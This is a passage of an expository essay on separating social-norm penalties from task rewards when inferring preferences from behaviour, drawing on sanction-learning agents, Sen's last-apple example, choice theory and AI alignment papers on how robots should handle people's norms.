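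The park calculation uses two seasons that both had fines, but the recovered value of 2 is a prediction about a park with none. Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini casts doubt on that extrapolation. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test, and promised some groups a bonus for each correct answer. The group offered the smallest bonus, a tenth of a shekel, did worse than the group offered none. Likewise, people facing a tiny chance of a fine may not behave much like they would with no fine. An observer who wants to know what the walker would do without the rule should, if possible, watch her without it for long enough to see whether old habits return.

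### Watching others impose sanctions

In the park and in the three studies, the observer knew about the sanction in advance. She could instead learn about it by watching inspectors write tickets or neighbours scold. If she sees 269 fines in 2,689 crossings, she can estimate the chance of a fine at 10 per cent, give or take about one percentage point. This gives her the $q$ in the equations, but not the cost of a fine or the task reward.

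*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from a public record of sanctions. The agents can hit each other with a beam that freezes the target for a while, and a second hit soon afterwards carries a penalty of 10. Every agent can see who hit whom and in what circumstances. When an agent could have hit another but didn't, this is recorded as approval.

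Each agent trains a classifier $\Psi$ to predict, from the scene $x$ in front of it, whether the group would disapprove. With $z=1$ for a hit and $z=0$ for restraint, training minimises the average of

$$-z\log\Psi(x)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(x)\big),$$

which is smallest when $\Psi(x)$ matches how often the group punishes in scenes like $x$. The agent also earns a bonus for punishing where the classifier predicts disapproval and loses reward for punishing elsewhere, so it helps enforce whatever norm it has learned.

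Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two simulated games. In one, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and got more reward than groups without it. Agents with the classifier didn't punish each other less often, so the gain seems to have come from a change in what they punished.

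Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. An observer who sees only that most agents in a group plant blue could easily conclude that they like blue berries. The record of hits points to another possible explanation, that they plant blue to avoid being hit, because agents that plant a different colour or don't plant at all are hit more often. This evidence comes from what others do to the planter, and doesn't depend on any assumption about what the planter wants.

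The record also has gaps, because when everyone obeys a norm, nobody is punished for breaking it and the classifier stops receiving examples. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier early for this reason. When they let training continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. They suspect the classifier either forgot a norm that nobody was breaking any more or learned from stray punishments of cooperative agents, but they couldn't establish which. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without the classifier, but worse than agents with the public record.

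A hit also isn't always a sanction, since agents use the beam to drive rivals away from berries. Vinitsky and colleagues give the human example of car horns, which drivers use both to rebuke each other and to warn of danger. An observer who counts every honk as a rebuke will infer norms that don't exist.

### Combining sanctions with compliance

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues note that learning norms from sanctions works well when sanctions are common and is harder when people mostly comply. An alternative is to look at which situations people avoid or always bring about. Their Bayesian method uses both compliance and violations. In the talk *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, Cranefield describes two sources of evidence for and against each candidate norm: the sanctions the learner sees, and the learner's reasoning about what the observed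 agents are trying to achieve.

The lawn example shows why the two are worth combining. Suppose the observer is trying to tell whether a park has a rule, with 10 per cent of crossings leading to a rebuke, or has no rule, with one crossing in a thousand leading to an unjustified rebuke. The table gives the factor by which each observation multiplies the odds that the rule exists.

| What the observer sees | Factor | What the factor depends on |
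|---|---|---|
| A crossing that leads to a rebuke | 100 | How often people get told off without a rule |
| A crossing with no rebuke | 0.90 | How strictly people enforce the rule |
| The walker goes round | 6.1 | The walker's task reward, here 2 |

An observer who initially gives a rule a 5 per cent chance of existing would raise that to 84 per cent after a single rebuke. Ten crossings without a rebuke would cut the odds to about a third of what they were.

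The observer will see the walker go round on many mornings even if nobody ever breaks the rule, but the factor of 6.1 is only as reliable as the assumed task reward. Cranefield's second source of evidence shares this weakness with the methods that take the task reward as given. The rebukes don't depend on what the walker wants, but the observer has to recognise them. If visitors to the park without a rule shouted at each other after one crossing in twenty, the factor of 100 would fall to 2.

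Knowing for certain that a rule exists is not enough to separate the walker's reward from the penalty. The observer knows which acts carry a penalty, and perhaps how often others punish them, but not how much the punishment bothers the walker. Observing her on two lawns with different rates of rebuke would be enough to find this out, by the same calculation as for the two seasons, provided that she wants to cross both lawns equally and the same rebuke bothers her equally on each.

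### Asking people for their reasons

The observer could also ask the walker why she goes round. Her answer can reveal motives that no change in enforcement would, including guilt. Asking parents might also have helped to tell apart the two accounts of the day-care fine, since those who feared expulsion would have given different reasons from those who felt they were exploiting a favour.

But a norm can affect what people say as well as what they do. A walker who would cross if nobody were looking may not want to admit it. Suppose the observer asks many walkers like her whether they would cross if the park had no rule. The true share is 88 per cent, but one in five of those who would cross deny it, so only 70 per cent say yes. The log-odds of a yes are then 0.87, which the observer takes as the task reward instead of the true value of 2. With a total reward of −1, the observer infers a penalty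 of −1.87 instead of −3. The more disgraceful people think it is to want to cross, the more of the penalty the observer mistakenly includes in the task reward.

Misreporting can also lead an observer to record a private dislike as a norm. For example, a guest who doesn't want to walk with her host may say that the rule forbids the short cut, because that sounds politer than the truth. People may also be sincerely wrong about their motives, particularly when the habit is old and they have never had to consider what they would do without it.

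People's answers are more trustworthy when they have consequences. Households could tick a box on DellaVigna and colleagues' flyer to decline a visit. Fisman and Miguel counted parking tickets for a similar reason, since most earlier evidence on corruption came from opinion surveys. A survey can also protect the people who answer it. If each walker privately tosses a coin, says yes on heads and tells the truth on tails, no single yes reveals anything shameful. If the true share is 88 per cent, 94 per cent will say yes, and the observer can recover the true share by doubling that figure and subtracting 100. This estimates the group's share but not any one walker's motive, and it works only if people trust the procedure enough to follow it.

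A language model could provide a different kind of testimony, because it is trained on a great deal of writing about what people disapprove of. The observer could use it to infer that a park probably forbids walking on the flowerbeds, even if nobody has ever been seen doing so there. This would help when a threat is so effective that there are no violations or punishments to observe. But enforcement often differs from the written rules, and the walker's behaviour depends on what she expects to happen in her own park. The model is therefore more useful for listing norms to look for than for measuring the penalty. To find out whether one of those norms keeps the walker off the grass, the observer would still need a change in enforcement or a visible rebuke.

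## Whether an internalised norm is part of the reward

If a walker stays off the grass because she thinks it wrong to walk there, changing the fine can't reveal her guilt. An observer has to decide whether that guilt counts as part of her reward or as a norm penalty before looking for a better way to calculate either one.

Suppose the park has no inspectors and nobody scolds anyone. Apart from the rule, crossing is worth 2 to the walker, but the guilt she feels about it subtracts 3, so she crosses on 27 per cent of mornings. By the definitions used so far, the guilt belongs to the norm penalty, but that doesn't determine whether a robot built to run her errands should value crossing at 2 or at −1.

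On what could be called the *preference view*, an internalised norm is a preference like any other, so the robot should use −1. On the *rule view*, she values crossing at 2 and also follows a rule that limits how she pursues what she values. On the *purpose view*, the answer depends on what the learned reward will be used for.

### The last apple

An example from choice theory, the part of economics that studies what choices reveal about preferences, seems to favour the rule view. It comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whom Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without, and she goes without out of politeness. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

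Economists usually call choices consistent if a single ranking of the options explains them all. No single ranking explains the guest's choices, because she goes without when one apple is left but takes an apple when there are two, yet she doesn't seem confused. Sen concluded that one can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the aims or values behind them.

The observer can measure the guest's guilt in this example because the norm applies to one *menu* (the set of options open to her) and not to the other. Suppose she is soft-optimal with $\beta=1$, an apple is worth 2 to her, and guilt subtracts 3 if she takes the last one. With two apples in the basket, she takes each of them 47 per cent of the time and nothing 6 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of a given apple over nothing are 2. With one apple left, the log-odds are −1. The difference of 3 is her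 guilt, which a change in the fine can't measure.

The calculation works only if the reward attaches to having an apple, whatever else is in the basket. A defender of the preference view can redescribe the options by saying that the guest likes apples but dislikes taking the last one. A single ranking then explains all the guest's choices. An algorithm does the same if its state records how many apples are left and its reward can take any value in each state. It assigns a reward of 2 to taking an apple when others remain and −1 to taking the last one, so the reward again includes the norm. If the options can be redescribed for every menu, some ranking will fit any set of choices.

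A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She declines because the offer of cocaine changes what she believes about the host, not because she has a rule against tea. Similarly, a guest may leave the last apple because every other guest has inspected it and put it back. An observer who forgets this will mistake the guest's suspicion about the apple for guilt about taking the last one.

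Many norms don't depend on the menu. Someone who never eats pork turns it down whatever else is on offer, whether she is following a religious rule or dislikes the taste. Varying the menu can expose only norms that forbid an act on some menus and allow it on others, so it can't expose the rule about the lawn.

### Known norms and unknown norms

Bossert and Suzumura wanted to keep the idea of rational choice without calling Sen's guest irrational. They write a norm as a list $N$ of pairs $(S,w)$, each of which means that the norm forbids choosing $w$ from the menu $S$. Let $A_N(S)$ be the options that the norm leaves open, and $C(S)$ the options that the person is willing to choose. Her choices are rational given the norm if some preference relation $R$ satisfies

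$$x\in C(S)\iff x\in A_N(S)\ \text{ and }\ x\,R\,y\ \text{ for every } y\in A_N(S),$$

where $x\,R\,y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. So she picks the best of what the norm allows, and the options it forbids tell the observer nothing about her preferences. The guest's refusal of the last apple no longer counts as evidence against her liking apples, and her choice from the fuller basket shows that she does like them.

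Choices can still refute this model. A choice *reveals* $x$ to be at least as good as $y$ if the guest chose $x$ from a menu on which the norm allowed $y$. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a suitable $R$ exists exactly when she is willing to choose any allowed option that her choices reveal to be at least as good as every allowed option on the menu. Suppose the norm forbids only taking the last apple, and she takes an apple from a basket of two but refuses to take one from a basket of three. The norm allows every option in both cases, so it can't explain the reversal, and the model fails. The model would also fail if she took the last apple.

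All this requires the observer to know the norm. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asked whether choices could also reveal the norm, and they almost never can. A norm that forbids everything the person didn't choose fits any behaviour. If she picks a single option from each menu, this norm is compatible with any preferences, because it permits only the option she picked. It plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward.

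Yamamori suggests a less absurd alternative, that the guest may be following a norm against embarrassing the host. On this reading, she would rather not have an apple, but when there are two she takes one so as not to seem rude. When there is only one, she goes without and pretends to be thinking of the other guests. This explanation fits the same two choices as Sen's but gives her the opposite taste. If her taste for apples is stable and she learns nothing new from the menu, we can conclude only that a norm forbade her to take the last apple, or to refuse one when there were two, or both.

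Yamamori found the condition under which exactly one norm fits a person's choices. The condition is very strict, and it fails whenever the person chooses a single option from every menu and at least one menu has two or more options. He proposes limiting the norms the observer considers, for instance to those that respect some ethical ranking of the options, which the observer has to supply.

### The case for each view

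The best argument for the preference view is that people got most of their preferences from others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways in which other people's norms and values shape a person's preferences. The influence can be instrumental, as when someone follows a norm because it is convenient, or constitutive, as in a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. Equality still seems to be among the things the feminist wants, even if she wouldn't have wanted it in a society without the idea.

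The view that an internalised norm is a preference has trouble with norms that apply only in some countries. The diner who has internalised the rule about trays ignores it in a country that doesn't have it, so her preference must be something like "do what the local rule requires". Her reward then depends on whether the norm is in force. To predict what she will do abroad, the observer still has to work out how much of her reward depends on the norm, even after calling the norm a preference.

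The rule view draws on how people explain themselves. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) object to using inverse reinforcement learning to make machines behave ethically. They argue that ethical judgement concerns an agent's intentions, its reasons, the norms it follows and what it would have done otherwise, and that a machine may learn what to do from a reward inferred from behaviour without learning why. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand look different, but both can fulfil a norm of attending to someone in pain. An inferred reward also contains no norm that a person could look up and correct if the machine makes a mistake.

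They also describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for 30 that is worth 60 to it, or walk out without paying and lose 100 if the shop catches it. Ignoring a small deduction for time spent in the shop, the shopper does better by stealing whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent, and a machine that learns its reward from this shopper will steal too. The example shows that a machine whose only norms are those in its demonstrators' rewards will lack any norm the demonstrators haven't internalised. It isn't quite an objection to the preference view, though, because that view concerns people who *have* internalised the norm.

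They also raise the memory problem that Kasenberg and colleagues later illustrated with the consent robot. In a three-state example, two norms together require the agent to alternate between two actions on successive visits to the middle state. No reward on those states can make an agent alternate reliably. Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed policy will be wrong half the time, but an agent that always takes the same action in the middle state does worse, because it breaks a norm on every visit after the first.

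The example is sound, but it doesn't distinguish norms from preferences. A preference for alternating between tea and coffee each day would cause the same difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also count the desire to keep a promise as a preference that ordinary reward functions can't easily express.

The strongest consideration for the purpose view is that "what she prefers" has several meanings, and different tasks require different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate *welfare* preferences, which concern only a person's own good, from *all-things-considered* preferences, which include moral and social considerations. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories. Their answers would help estimate their enjoyment but wouldn't settle whether they think, all things considered, that such a model should exist. Similarly, a park manager needs the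 walker's −1 to forecast footprints on the lawn, but needs the 2 to know how much the walker gives up by following the rule.

The weakness of this view is that it lets designers postpone the question indefinitely. Many systems have several purposes at once, and a robot that both forecasts what its owner will do and acts for her must choose a number.

### A queue, a dress rule and an oppressive rule

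Suppose a woman faces three rules with the same payoffs. Breaking any one of them would be worth 2 to her if no norm applied, her guilt would subtract 3, and she fears no sanction. She breaks each rule 27 per cent of the time. The rules therefore cannot be told apart by her behaviour, or even by the true split of her reward.

Suppose a customer who has internalised the norm against pushing in sends a robot to buy bread at a bakery. If the reward for pushing in is −1, including her guilt, the robot usually waits its turn. If she is in a hurry and pushing in becomes worth 5 before the guilt, the robot pushes in 88 per cent of the time, as she would herself. But the people in the queue have a claim to their places that doesn't depend on how guilty she feels. If she had never internalised the norm, her robot would push in 88 per cent of the time even on an ordinary day.

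The rule view does better here because every robot waits, whoever owns it, but it still has to allow for a customer who is about to faint. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers one way to do this, by treating a rule as the stored result of an agreement people would reach and working out the agreement again when circumstances change. For example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer serve a purpose once the emergency is over.

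Now suppose the rule is that people cover their heads in public. This is a silly rule in the sense of *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, which stresses that such rules may mean a great deal to those who follow them. Its main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that help an arrow fly, and so break the group's rules. The evidence that these are rules is that the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he alone doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

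The preference view works well for the head covering as long as the woman stays in her own country. Her robot packs a scarf, as she would, and this takes little effort. If she moves to a country without the rule, the robot can't tell from her past behaviour whether she will want to keep wearing it. The rule view has a different problem. A robot that treats every enforced rule as equally binding will relax them all equally when it can't obey them all, and may delay leaving a burning house to look for the scarf. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* argues that the robot should give up the silly rules first. To do that, it needs to know how much each rule matters, which a bare list of forbidden acts doesn't include.

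The dress rule may also be worth following for a reason that isn't in anyone's reward. In the paper's simulations, silly rules helped groups survive a false alarm about enforcement because they let people see how many of their neighbours still punished violations. When most members had in fact stopped punishing, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for the members because the group no longer benefited them. When members were already confident about enforcement, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Nobody in the 2018 model likes or dislikes the silly acts, so an observer who asked each member what the dress rule was worth to her would miss its value to the group. The paper leaves open whether many machines that ignored such rules would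 do harm.

Silly rules are arbitrary, which makes them easy to recognise as norms and also useful in experiments. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models with 48 rules unlikely to appear in their training data, so that the experimenters can attribute any compliance to learning.

The hardest case is a rule that women may not travel without a male relative's permission. Suppose a woman who has internalised this rule now lives where nobody would stop her, but she still feels guilty about travelling alone. On the preference view, her robot values such a trip at −1 and seldom suggests one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and that many norms shape preferences against a person's own interests.

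The rule view at least makes the rule visible, so that she or someone else can question it. But a robot that gave the rule strict priority would never book a ticket, so it would enforce the rule more strictly than she does, since she travels 27 per cent of the time. Bossert and Suzumura say that they don't endorse every norm their model can represent.

The purpose view works for a railway company, which needs −1 to forecast this year's sales, and for a reformer, who needs 2 to estimate how often the woman would travel if her guilt faded. But it doesn't settle whether the robot should book the ticket. If the robot used 2, it would be overriding her conscience because an outsider disapproves of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider having a machine serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed, but they note that this doesn't help if her preferences changed for reasons other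 than learning or reflection. For hard choices, they suggest that a good assistant should help the person make an informed decision and not pretend to know which option is best. Here the robot could tell her about the trains and let her decide.

Even an observer who perfectly separated task reward from guilt might miss the harm a norm does. The participants in Tan and Ong's experiment expected norms to change what people want. If the woman grew up never thinking of travel as something to enjoy, her task reward might be 0 and her guilt 1. The total would still be −1, and the observer would correctly report that she has little wish to travel. A low task reward is therefore not evidence that a rule does people no harm.

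### Building systems that act for people

Arnold and colleagues want machines to store norms as explicit logical statements and to maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. In their illustration, an agent in a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals. A norm forbids the nearer one, so the agent learns to go to the other, even if the forbidden goal has the higher reward. The researchers wrote this norm themselves, but they suggest that machines could also learn norms from instructions in ordinary language, or by inferring rules from examples, which they admit is still difficult.

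Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also look for norms outside the individual's reward. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, and that preferences are evidence about values and norms rather than the target. They interpret the usual way of training language models on human ratings the same way. A rater who judges whether an answer is harmless is mostly applying a standard, not reporting what she would enjoy reading. The designers want the model to learn that standard, so an algorithm that removed it from her judgements would discard the information they need.

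Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the ratings are a snapshot from the day they were collected, and that a deployed model keeps optimising for them as its users and the world change. If the ratings combine tastes with norms, nobody can update the norms separately.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward model that people could edit. It would learn a score directly from examples of expert behaviour, without training an agent at the same time. Teams of programs and human experts would then search the model for errors and patch them. The paper is a blueprint with one illustration, a toy world where an audit finds a wrongly scored region and a patch corrects it. It suggests social norms as one application.

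Malomgré and Simoens's score measures how closely a situation resembles what the experts did, so it wouldn't separate norms from task rewards, and they don't claim that it would. A lawn that the experts avoid gets a low score whether they feared a fine, felt guilty or disliked wet shoes. If the park abolished its rule, an editor could raise the score, but she would need other information to decide how far. One of the proposed uses couldn't enforce a norm, because it adds the score as potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. For agents that are unsafe to begin with, Malomgré and Simoens suggest a hard penalty instead.

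There is a good case for leaving people's norms in the objective of a machine that serves them. A robot that assigned crossing a reward of 2 would cross the lawn 88 per cent of the time on the walker's behalf. She would be ashamed of that, and she hasn't asked for a robot that acts as if she had no conscience. Behaviour also gives better evidence about the total reward than about its parts. Removing the norm requires further assumptions, and if they are wrong, the robot may remove a private dislike instead and walk on grass that she simply can't stand. Finally, a weighted norm can be outweighed in an emergency, whereas a strict rule gives way only if someone has written in the exception.

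These are good reasons for the robot to *act* on her norms, but none of them requires it to record the norms as part of her task reward. It could store 2 for crossing and −3 for her guilt separately, and add them when it decides. Today it would behave just like a robot that stored only −1. If she stopped believing in the rule, she could tell it to drop the −3, and it wouldn't have to relearn her reward from months of new walks. The people in the bakery queue would still need a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's guilt, and the woman who wants to travel would have to decide for herself whether to keep her −3.
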